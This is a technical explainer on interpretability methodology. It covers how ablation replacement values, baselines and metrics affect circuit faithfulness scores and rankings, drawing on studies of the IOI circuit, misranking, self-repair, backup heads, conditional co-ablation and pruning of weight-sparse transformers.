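### Alternatives to a percentage

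The simplest alternative is the increase in loss, which is 0.3 for autoencoder A. It needs no floor and shows readers the damage directly. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) fine-tune the language model around an autoencoder to reduce this increase. Fine-tuning changes the model, so a smaller increase afterward no longer measures how well the autoencoder captured the original model.

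The same increase in loss can matter more in one model than in another. Going from 1.5 to 2.0 is probably a much greater setback than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements get harder as the loss falls. Averaging the loss over many tokens can also hide changes that cancel out. If a reconstruction makes the right token more probable half the time and less probable the other half, the average loss may stay the same even though every prediction has changed.

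KL divergence, which Li and Janson use to measure mismatch, avoids this cancellation because any change in the model's predictions raises it. But like a raw loss, it has no obvious scale. It may also understate damage in large models, which might still predict common words well after losing most of their internal computation.

Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much training compute would produce an equally good model. The calculation has three steps:

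1. Train or find several models of the same family, and fit a curve that relates their loss to the compute used in training.
2. Measure the large model's loss with the reconstruction in place.
3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches that loss, and divide it by the compute used to train the large model.

The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on loss recovered with zero ablation as the floor, but using its reconstructions in GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

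The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Autoencoder A scores 96% with the zero-ablation floor, but if a tenfold increase in compute lowered the invented model's loss by 0.3, using A would make the model equivalent to one with 10% of the compute. If a tenfold increase lowered the loss by only 0.15, the model would be equivalent to one with 1% of the compute.

This measure gives a better sense of how much ability the model has lost, but it is harder to calculate. It requires smaller models trained in a similar way, and the curve is difficult to fit precisely. Comparing layers also remains a problem. A poor reconstruction of a layer that contributes little will correspond to only a small loss of compute, so a researcher who wants to know what share of the layer's contribution survives still needs an ablation baseline. Two models with the same average loss may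 also make quite different mistakes.

Publishing the intact loss, the loss with the explanation and the loss under each floor would let readers calculate any of these percentages themselves. A revision of the gated autoencoder paper added the underlying losses so that others could scale them as they wished.

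## How much scores and rankings change on the same circuits

For one layer of one model, changing the floor rescales every score but can't change which explanation ranks higher. Changing the replacement value changes the ablated run, so it can affect both the scores and the rankings. Researchers measure these effects by keeping a circuit fixed and changing only how they test it.

### Six choices behind one percentage

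Miller and colleagues divide the design of a circuit test into six choices, one of which is the replacement value. The table lists the six choices and what Wang and colleagues picked for each when they tested the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Some of the options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the circuit | Layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What the researcher ablates | A component's whole output, a single connection, a full path from input to output | Whole outputs |
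| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, means, resampled activations | Means |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Noising or denoising | Noising |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made the same six choices. Readers therefore can't directly compare percentages from different studies in this group.

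The IOI circuit originally scored 87%, meaning that the circuit alone kept that share of the intact model's average logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested it with different replacement values and token positions, and ablated single connections as well as whole outputs.

Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them, as the worked examples predict. The difference was statistically significant when ablating whole outputs (p = 0.00001) but not when ablating connections.

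Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole outputs. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and distinguished between token positions, the median score was well above 100%, so whatever the test removed must, on balance, have been pushing the model away from the right name. They find this result worrying because this version of the test best matches the original claim, which was about particular connections at particular positions.

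Ablating single connections doesn't always raise scores, however. It lowered them for the token-copying circuits in Pythia models described earlier.

Some less obvious details also affected the IOI score:

- The circuit scored higher on prompts in which the repeated name comes first, as in "John and Mary …, John", than on prompts in which it comes second.
- The score rose with the number of ABC prompts in the average, as described earlier.
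- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than dividing one average logit difference by the other, as Wang and colleagues did.

As with loss recovered, a few prompts on which the intact model barely prefers the right name can dominate an average of percentages. Miller and colleagues found several prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

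#### The spread between prompts

Even without the extreme cases, scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half of scores spanning up to about 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit's scores should also have a low spread, because otherwise very high and very low scores may cancel out in the average. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

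When the spread is large, a reader can't take 87% as the circuit's typical performance on a single sentence. The spread alone doesn't reveal which part of the explanation is wrong. It could come from missing heads, from heads that help on some sentence templates and hurt on others, or from averages that suit some templates better than others.

### Two more circuits

Miller and colleagues also retested a circuit from a four-layer, attention-only model that completes Python documentation strings. The model has to name the next argument of a function, and the score is the share of prompts on which the correct name gets the highest logit. The researchers who found this circuit had specified connections and token positions, but they used neither in their test and instead resampled whole outputs at every position.

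When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit scored much higher with means than with resampled activations. They note that the original researchers might have trusted their circuit much less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had used means for connections. Limiting the circuit to its specified token positions also gave low scores, which suggests that its heads matter at positions the explanation leaves out. For the IOI circuit, distinguishing between positions gave higher scores.

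The sports circuit in Pythia 2.8B is the most extreme case. When Miller and colleagues resampled everything outside the proposed circuit, its accuracy was 0%, the same as when the whole model is resampled. The circuit did far better when they used mean ablation instead.

The 0% doesn't refute the original claim, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers who proposed the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls an athlete's sport, not to list every part needed to give the answer. The circuit could contain the parts that recall the sport, and misleading signals from the rest of the model could still outweigh them. But a reader who saw only the 0% would probably conclude that the circuit had nothing to do with the task.

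### A known program with two correct circuits

When a circuit in a trained model scores badly, either the circuit or the test may be wrong. The Tracr model described earlier avoids this ambiguity because Miller and colleagues could read its program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x, so for the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

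The model has two layers, but its first attention layer and second MLP layer do nothing. The rest of the computation works roughly like this:

1. The first MLP layer marks every x with a 1 and every other character with a 0, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. The attention head in the second layer gets the position of each character, 1 to 5, directly from the input.
3. The head uses these positions to average the marks up to the current character. At the fourth character, the average is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1/2.

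The direct connection from the input to the head seems unnecessary under resampling but essential under zero ablation. Resampling replaces the input with another string, such as z, w, w, y, x, which has different letters but the same positions, 1 to 5. Zero ablation removes the position information that the head needs to identify earlier characters.

Both results are correct. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation method and the measure of performance.

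Earlier researchers had graded the three automatic searches against the zero-ablation circuit, and their comparison had a second problem. Two of the searches originally ranked whole components rather than connections, and the graders then included every connection between two important components. Some of those connections could be unimportant, so these two searches might have been unable to find the correct circuit with any replacement value. With both problems fixed, all three searches also succeeded in a second compiled model, which reverses a list.

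The idea that the ablation partly defines the task explains the difference between zero ablation and resampling well, but it doesn't explain every difference in the IOI results. The rest of the variation in scores is measurement error or a choice of summary. Averaging over seven prompts instead of a hundred gives a noisier estimate of the same quantity, and changing the order of averaging affects how the researcher summarizes the results rather than what the circuit has to do.

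Miller and colleagues consider some choices settled. If researchers specify a circuit as a set of connections, they should ablate connections when they test it, and if they specify token positions, the test should use those positions. For the other choices, Miller and colleagues say there often isn't a clearly correct method, and they ask researchers to describe their method exactly.

### Necessity and specificity under zeros and means

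Li and Subramani's results changed much less when they switched from zero ablation to mean ablation. Unlike Miller and colleagues, they ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest of the model running.

They built each task's circuit from 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used an automatic method to score every part of the model and kept the top 10%. The circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts per task. For mean ablation, they averaged over corrupted prompts for the task under test, separately at each token position.

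The experiments used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. RelP (relevance patching) modifies the gradient calculation. Either method can score whole heads and MLP blocks or individual MLP neurons.

#### Specificity

Li and Subramani wanted to know whether a circuit is specific to its task, since a model could need the same parts for everything. Their measure is

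specificity gap = drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG found, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points with zero ablation and 1.6 with mean ablation. For those that RelP found, it was 5.4 and 6.9. The EAP-IG gap more than doubles with mean ablation, but it is close to zero under both baselines, so the conclusion is the same.

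Neuron circuits were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP under zero ablation. The exception was IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy on the task.

The low specificity of the larger parts comes from overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, and 14 of these are MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that such blocks perform general computations that every task depends on. They also ablated only the components that appear in one task's circuit and not another's. Ablating these components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, except that ablating the addition components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

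#### How closely zeros and means agree

Li and Subramani compared the drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation for 180 combinations of model, circuit and task. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the correlation between the two drops was 0.97 with both EAP-IG and RelP scoring. For neuron circuits, it was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

These drops are raw differences in accuracy, not corrected for the harm done by ablating random parts, so the agreement can't come only from the random control in the necessity formula. The correlation shows only that circuits whose ablation did more harm with zeros also tended to do more harm with means. The size of the drops could still differ between zeros and means, although average necessity also changed little. Under RelP, for example, it was 0.11 with zeros and 0.14 with means.

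This agreement may be weak evidence about which replacement value is better. Many of these circuits contain a large share of a model's MLP blocks, and in the two Gemma models more than 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits are MLP blocks. Removing that many blocks could break the model regardless of what replaces them. Accuracy also ignores changes in the model's confidence. Li and Subramani ablate a limited set of parts, so their results can't show that a faithfulness test, which ablates nearly everything outside the circuit, would be equally stable.

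#### Consistency

The study also measures *consistency*, the share of each prompt's own circuit that appears in the circuit for the whole task. Under EAP-IG, median consistency was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore stable across prompts, though not specific to a task. Neuron circuits are task-specific but vary from prompt to prompt.

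Switching from zeros to means in the final test can't change these consistency figures, because they depend only on which parts the search selected. The search method, however, greatly affects which parts are selected. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the search method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so a finding that holds under both zeros and means can still depend on how the researcher found the circuit.

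### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Differences in percentages matter more because the better of two circuits does not always get the higher score. Suppose, for example, that component U always outputs 5 and component V outputs s, which is +1 or −1. Later layers compute U + V − 5, so the model's answer is s. A researcher may keep only one of the two components.

| Component kept | Squared error, zeros | Squared error, means | Answers with the right sign, resampling |
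|---|---|---|---|
| V | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| U | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Only V carries information about the answer. Mean ablation and resampling both rank V above U, but zero ablation ranks U higher because removing the constant 5 causes a large error.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this happens with real circuits. They call it *misranking* when a faithfulness score prefers a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well than another circuit of the same size. Their experiment had five steps:

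1. They started with a *reference circuit* for each of 14 tasks. Four are published circuits from small language models, for IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation strings and acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a benchmark of small artificial transformers with known circuits.
2. They made rival circuits by removing some of the reference circuit's parts and adding the same number from outside it. They swapped between one part and 75% of the parts, with 30 random versions at each level where possible. The parts were connections in every task except acronyms, where they were whole heads.
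3. They scored every circuit on 100 prompts by replacing the signals outside it with resampled activations, means or zeros. The main score was the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the intact model's, where a smaller divergence means a more faithful circuit.
4. They judged every circuit on 100 other prompts by how often its answer matched the intact model's. This held-out test always used resampling. For Greater-Than, they counted how often the circuit completed the sentence with a later year.
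5. They compared circuits in pairs and counted how often the score preferred the one that did worse on the held-out test.

Both circuits in a pair are the same size, so the better one can't score better just by keeping more of the model. The table shows the share of pairs that KL divergence misranked in the four language-model tasks. One circuit in each pair is the reference circuit in the upper half of the table, while both are edited versions in the lower half.

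| Pair | Task | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and edited | IOI | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| | Greater-Than | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| | Documentation strings | 8.7% | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| | Acronyms | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Two edited | IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| | Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| | Documentation strings | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| | Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

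On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked more than half of the pairs of edited circuits, which is worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that zero ablation ranked higher gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often than the other, on average. Mean ablation worked nearly as well as resampling on this task.

On IOI, zero ablation rarely misranked pairs that included the published circuit, while mean ablation misranked about a third of them. Nearly all of mean ablation's errors involved moderately edited circuits. It misranked the published circuit against 25 of the 30 circuits with 5% of their connections swapped and 24 of the 30 with 10% swapped, but against none of those with 50% or more swapped. The published circuit agreed with the intact model on 99.0% of held-out answers, compared with an average of 94.7% for the circuits with 5% swapped and 87.0% for those with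 10% swapped.

#### The measure also matters

On IOI, zero ablation had a lower error rate than mean ablation when Geng and colleagues scored the runs by KL divergence, but a much higher one when they scored the same runs by logit difference. With logit difference, zero ablation misranked 79% of the pairs that included the published IOI circuit, while mean ablation misranked only 5%.

KL divergence covers the model's predictions for every possible next token, so a circuit can improve its score by getting unrelated words right. The logit difference, as Geng and colleagues use it, gives a higher score for a larger margin, even one that exceeds the intact model's. The held-out test counts only the final answer. For IOI, the most heavily edited circuits agreed with the intact model about 48% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between two names.

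Some of what the study counts as misranking must come from this mismatch between measures. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger one can leave it the same. But the mismatch can't explain why the error rate for KL divergence on Greater-Than rises from 4.4% to 53.4%, because only the replacement value changed, while the measure, circuits and held-out results stayed the same.

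#### How much the errors cost

An error rate counts misranking two nearly tied circuits the same as a serious mistake. When resampling misranked a circuit against the published IOI circuit, their scores on the held-out test differed by an average of 0.33 percentage points. The test used 100 prompts with three resampled runs each, so this is one answer in 300. A difference this small could easily be due to the particular prompts.

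Among all pairs of edited circuits in the four language-model tasks, the preferred circuit was at least 5 points worse in 0.7% of pairs with resampling, 5.9% with means and 21% with zeros. The difference between zeros and resampling is larger for these serious errors than for errors in general.

#### Circuits from automatic searches

Randomly edited circuits may differ from the circuits researchers choose between in practice. Geng and colleagues therefore used four automatic searches, EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns which connections to keep). They ran each search 30 times per task with different prompts and compared circuits of the same size from the same search.

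In the four language-model tasks, the share of pairs that KL divergence misranked under resampling ranged from 13.2% for Edge-SP to 24.4% for EAP-IG. Over all four searches, the rate was 18.0% with resampling, 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros. These rates were mostly higher than for the edited circuits, but the average loss was smaller, at 1.4, 2.3 and 5.6 points respectively. Searches tend to return circuits of similar quality, so the circuits are harder to rank but a wrong choice matters less.

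Combining several measures didn't solve the problem. In 8.5% of the comparisons, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures (KL divergence, the logit difference and a similar measure based on probabilities).

### The yardstick uses resampling

An obvious objection to these results is that the held-out test itself uses resampling. This gives an advantage to scores that also use resampling, because they test each circuit under nearly the same conditions. Under zero ablation, a circuit must supply constants that resampling would provide. Its ranking could therefore disagree with resampling because it measures something different, not because it is wrong.

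In the example with U and V, using zeros instead of resampling in the last column would remove much of the apparent error. V alone would always give a negative answer and be right half the time, while U alone would always answer 0. Neither would beat guessing, so there would be little reason to say that zero ablation had missed a good circuit.

Geng and colleagues defend the held-out test by arguing that it detects damage to circuits researchers already trust. The published IOI circuit agrees with the intact model on 99.0% of held-out answers, and the ten InterpBench reference circuits on 97.3% to 100%. Agreement generally falls as they replace more of a reference circuit. For IOI, it drops from an average of 99.0% after a single swap to 47.7% when they replace three quarters of the connections. They also point out that misranking occurs even when the score and the held-out test both use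 resampling.

This defence shows that the held-out test measures something real, but the test may still favour some replacement values over others. The defence is also weaker for documentation strings, where the published circuit matches the intact model on only 34% of answers. Misranking still occurs under resampling, so sharing a replacement value doesn't guarantee agreement, but the rates are low, as one would expect if sharing it helps.

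The InterpBench models provide a partial check, because their circuits are known, which gives a reason beyond the held-out test to prefer the reference circuit. Among pairs that included the reference circuit, the score misranked 2.8% with resampling, 4.7% with means and 30.5% with zeros. In one of the ten models, the circuits that wrongly scored above the known one with zero ablation matched 61 points fewer answers than it did, on average. This looks like a serious failure of zero ablation, though the evidence isn't fully independent of the replacement value either, since the Tracr example shows that even a known circuit can be complete for resampling and incomplete for zeros.

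Any test of a circuit on its own has to replace the complement with something, so no such test is completely neutral. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation in the held-out test would at least show how many of the errors persist under a different replacement. Until then, the 53.4% for Greater-Than is strong evidence that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits very differently, but weaker evidence that the resampling ranking is right.

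### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call *context distortion*. Replacing signals outside a circuit gives the parts inside it inputs that never occur in the intact model. A circuit can score well because its parts are robust to the replacement signals, even if another circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better. Li and Janson describe a similar effect, which they call spoofing.

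Geng and colleagues tested the explanation on 100 misranked pairs from the automatic searches. They chose pairs in which the better circuit led by at least 0.5 points on the held-out test and KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. Half of the errors came from resampling, a quarter from mean ablation and a quarter from zero ablation.

For each pair, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the two circuits and checked whether the better circuit now ranked higher. They grouped the connections by the component that receives them and first tried restoring 80% of the groups, then 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. At each level, they tried ten selections of groups. A selection had to correct the ranking on both the first set of prompts and the held-out set.

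At least one selection corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 errors from resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the groups was enough, and the first successful selection at that level typically restored signals to a single component. Resampling can therefore still give a circuit misleading inputs, even though it uses real activations from other prompts.

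The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because each pair had up to 50 chances to show a reversal. If restoring signals reshuffled the ranking at random, ten independent tries would produce at least one reversal 99.9% of the time. Checking on new prompts guards against selections that work only by luck on the first set, but a reshuffled ranking could be as stable across prompts as the original. Still, chance alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the tries weren't independent and, at the 5% level, only 72 pairs showed a reversal even on the first set.

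A useful control would restore signals in the same way for pairs the score had ranked correctly. If this reversed those rankings just as often, the result would show that the rankings are fragile, but not that intact signals help the score rank the better circuit higher. Geng and colleagues say they didn't run matched random controls or test whether the location of the restored signals mattered.

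They also don't propose restoration as a better way to score circuits. The restored signals come from the intact model running on the same prompt, so they can contain parts of the answer that the circuit would otherwise have to compute. Restoring enough of these signals would make almost any circuit look faithful.

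## Completeness tests, backup components and cancelling errors

A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so it doesn't show what happens when part of the circuit fails or when only some of the outside parts are missing. A faithful circuit can therefore omit backup parts that the model would use if a main part failed. A circuit can also score well because a search ablated important parts whose effects happened to cancel.

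### The completeness test on the IOI circuit

The completeness test removes the same set K of circuit parts from both the circuit C and the full model M. The circuit passes if the gap between their average logit differences, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, stays small for every K. When K is empty, this is the ordinary faithfulness gap.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, far too many to test, so Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways:

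- at random
- as a whole class of heads with the same role, such as the name movers
- by a greedy search, which builds K one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible

The random sets and whole classes gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

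Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on a naive circuit, which leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name. Its faithfulness score was 0.1. If this measures the same gap as the 0.46 they report for the full circuit, the naive circuit matches the model better. But removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the full model did much better than it did after the same heads were removed from both.

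The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so both fail the hardest test and only the easier tests separate the better explanation from the worse one. This could mean the full circuit is still missing a lot, or that a thorough enough search can find some combination of ablations that produces a large gap for any imperfect circuit.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun copying it. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, but two copied both names equally and the other two favoured the wrong name.

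This compensation is called *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from training with dropout, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that one attention layer can compensate for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token is currently highest-scoring. If an ablation reduces that token's score, these layers presumably lower it less, which would offset part of the ablation's effect.

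Attention heads can compensate in a similar way. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the names and the negative heads, which suppress names, attend more. Without the name movers, both effects reverse. The backup heads promote the right name more and the negative heads suppress it less, so part of the recovery comes from weaker suppression, without any spare copy of the name movers. The paper measures each later component's share of the repair as

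share = change in its direct effect on the output / total change over all later components

Layer normalisation can also hide the damage from an ablation. It divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size before later components use it. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the division scales up whatever remains. Suppose a head adds 0.1 to a logit difference and the rest of the model adds 10. If ablating the head scales up the rest by 2%, the logit difference rises from 10.1 to 10.2, so the head appears to have been lowering it.

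*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this effect with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The heads and the MLP in each layer of this model run in parallel, so only the final normalisation can change in response to the head's removal. Setting the head's output to zero could increase the logit difference even when the head's contribution was positive. A resampled activation should cause less rescaling, because it is usually about as large as the original.

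### How the replacement value can hide a backup

A backup head becomes active only if the main head's failure changes something in the network, and the replacement value can determine whether it does.

Suppose component A outputs 3s, where s is +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half. Component B is a backup that outputs 3s when A's output is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The model adds the two outputs, and its performance is this sum times s, so the intact model scores 3. B outputs 0 whenever A is intact, so a circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful under zero, mean or resample ablation. The table shows the completeness test with K = {A}.

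| Replacement for A | B's output | Model without A | Circuit without A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3s | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over balanced prompts (0) | 3s | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over prompts where s is +1 in 90% of cases (2.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled (3 or −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With zero ablation, the circuit fails the completeness test because it lacks the backup component, B. With resampled activations, B never becomes active, so the same circuit passes. Mean ablation can give either result, depending on the reference distribution. In Redwood's dropout example, the main component looks unimportant once its backup takes over. Here, the replacement value also determines whether a researcher counts the backup as missing.

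An account of how the model normally gets its answer can leave out B, but someone who plans to disable a behaviour by removing A needs to know about B.

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over ABC prompts, but the backup heads still took over, and the logit difference fell by 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment on its own prompts, with zeros in place of the averages. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Because the prompts also differed, the replacement value may not explain the difference between the two drops.

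### Conditional co-ablation

In the worked example, ablating B alone changes nothing, just as if B were irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves more generally that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. To tell them apart, a researcher has to disable the main part first.

The method has five steps:

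1. The researcher supplies a set S of main parts. For IOI, these are the three name movers.
2. With S working, the researcher ablates each other head on its own and measures how far the model's predictions move.
3. The researcher ablates all of S together and records the new predictions.
4. With S still ablated, the researcher ablates each other head in turn and measures how far the predictions move from those in step 3.
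5. Each head's score is its effect in step 4 minus its effect in step 2.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. If an ablation raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is right because the model's probabilities don't change.

Subtracting the effect in step 2 is important because it distinguishes backups from heads that are always important. Heads that are always important have large effects in both steps, so they get low scores, while a backup's effect grows once S is removed.

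The study tested whether the method ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidate heads. It measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by step 4 alone scored 0.758 with zeros, while the full method scored 0.941. The table compares the full method with ordinary single ablations under four replacement values.

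| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The Gaussian replacement is random noise with the same mean and spread as the head's real activations. Scores from single ablations depend more on the replacement value, with a range of 0.15 compared with 0.03 for conditional co-ablation. Replacing activations with zeros gave the lowest score for both.

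The high score under resampling seems to conflict with the worked example, in which resampling kept the backup inactive. The reference distribution may explain the difference. The study drew each resampled activation from any token position in any of its 96 prompts, and each prompt has about 14 tokens, so only about one draw in 14 would come from the final position, where the name movers copy a name. Most draws would come from positions where the name mover isn't copying an answer, which may activate the backups much as a zero does. A stricter test would use the name mover's activation from the final position of another prompt.

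#### How well the scores identify real backups

The labels give the method some advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effect on the output after ablating the name movers, which is close to what conditional co-ablation measures. A ranking based on the change in that direct effect has an even higher ROC-AUC, 0.971. A high ROC-AUC can still leave other heads near the top of the ranking. With zero ablation, only four of the eight documented backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads.

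Other controls are more convincing. The study searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those at similar depths to the name movers whose removal did about as much damage. When it used the 16 best matches as S, the average score for finding the backups fell to 0.40. So damaging the model by a similar amount isn't enough to expose these backups.

The study also checked whether the selected heads carry out the repair. It ablated the name movers while holding the eight highest-ranked heads at their intact outputs, so those heads couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for eight random heads. Fixing the layer normalisation at its intact scale raised the ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

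Adding the selected heads to a circuit should also make it more complete. The study tested this with a version of the completeness test in which K is always the three name movers. It compared how much the logit difference drops in the full model and in the circuit:

incompleteness = |drop in the full model − drop in the circuit|

The incomplete circuit had an incompleteness score of 0.47, and the documented circuit scored 0.30. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to the incomplete circuit lowered its score to 0.24. Adding the heads with the largest step 4 effects lowered it further, to 0.18, even though ablating those heads matched ablating the documented backups less closely. A circuit can therefore get a better score by including generally important heads instead of the right backups.

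The evidence is weaker outside the name movers. In 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism in GPT-2 small, the method's scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. For circuits that continue repeated sequences, adding the selected heads worked better than adding random ones in all eight other models, but in three of them, adding the next most obvious heads of the same type worked at least as well.

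### Circuits chosen by pruning

Leaving backup components out of a circuit makes it incomplete without lowering its faithfulness. A search that chooses which components to ablate can introduce a different error if its score improves whenever an ablation lowers the loss.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models learned to write Python, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

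For each task, Gao and colleagues used gradient descent to choose which nodes to keep. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a part of the model reads or writes information. They froze every other node at its average over the training data and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, at which the right answer typically gets a probability of 86%. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit for closing strings needs 12 nodes and 9 connections.

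#### The case for mean ablation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, even its requirement that irrelevant parts work with any value they take on the training data was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They still defend means against Redwood's three objections:

- Unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes. Even then, they should hurt performance much more often than they help.
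- Unpredictable effects add noise and probably make circuits look worse on average, so they are unlikely to exaggerate how interpretable a model is.
- Removing variation that the model needs could be a problem. To make this less likely, they also ablated the circuit itself and found that performance collapsed.

Gao and colleagues also argue that mean ablation produces more complete circuits than patching does. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the nodes that copy the name to the end of the prompt. Patching made good scores easier to get, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

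The claim that unusual activations usually hurt is reasonable for randomly chosen nodes, but much weaker for nodes chosen by a search that minimizes loss, because the search selects for the exceptions where unusual activations lower the loss. Gao and colleagues also adjust the scale and offset of the pruned model's final logits, and say they are unsure whether this is principled in general.

#### Evidence that pruning can mislead

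*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, an online post written as part of an Anthropic fellowship, tested the pruning method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The author mostly replicated the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found signs that the circuits don't reflect how the models work.

The clearest evidence comes from a nonsense task. The model normally continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and uses "she" after a female name. The nonsense task changed the targets to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. There is no good reason for a model to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. By this measure, the nonsense task was only a little harder than the real one, which needed about 10 nodes.

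Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the model. In the intact model, one attention head attended back to the name. In the pruned version, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because it kept nodes that were nearly inactive except at names. Other nodes also had different functions before and after pruning.

These differences affected predictions on new prompts. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The author pruned on prompts where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The author ran pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with low loss. On prompts where both people had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the intact model was right 81% of the time.

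The post's evidence applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because its author used zero ablation where Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The author switched to zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits, but later thought that means might have been more faithful, though a circuit for matching pronouns would then have needed about 100 nodes. Another researcher commented on the post that they generally found smaller circuits with mean ablation. The author also says that the results are evidence against the pruning method and have little bearing on training sparse models.

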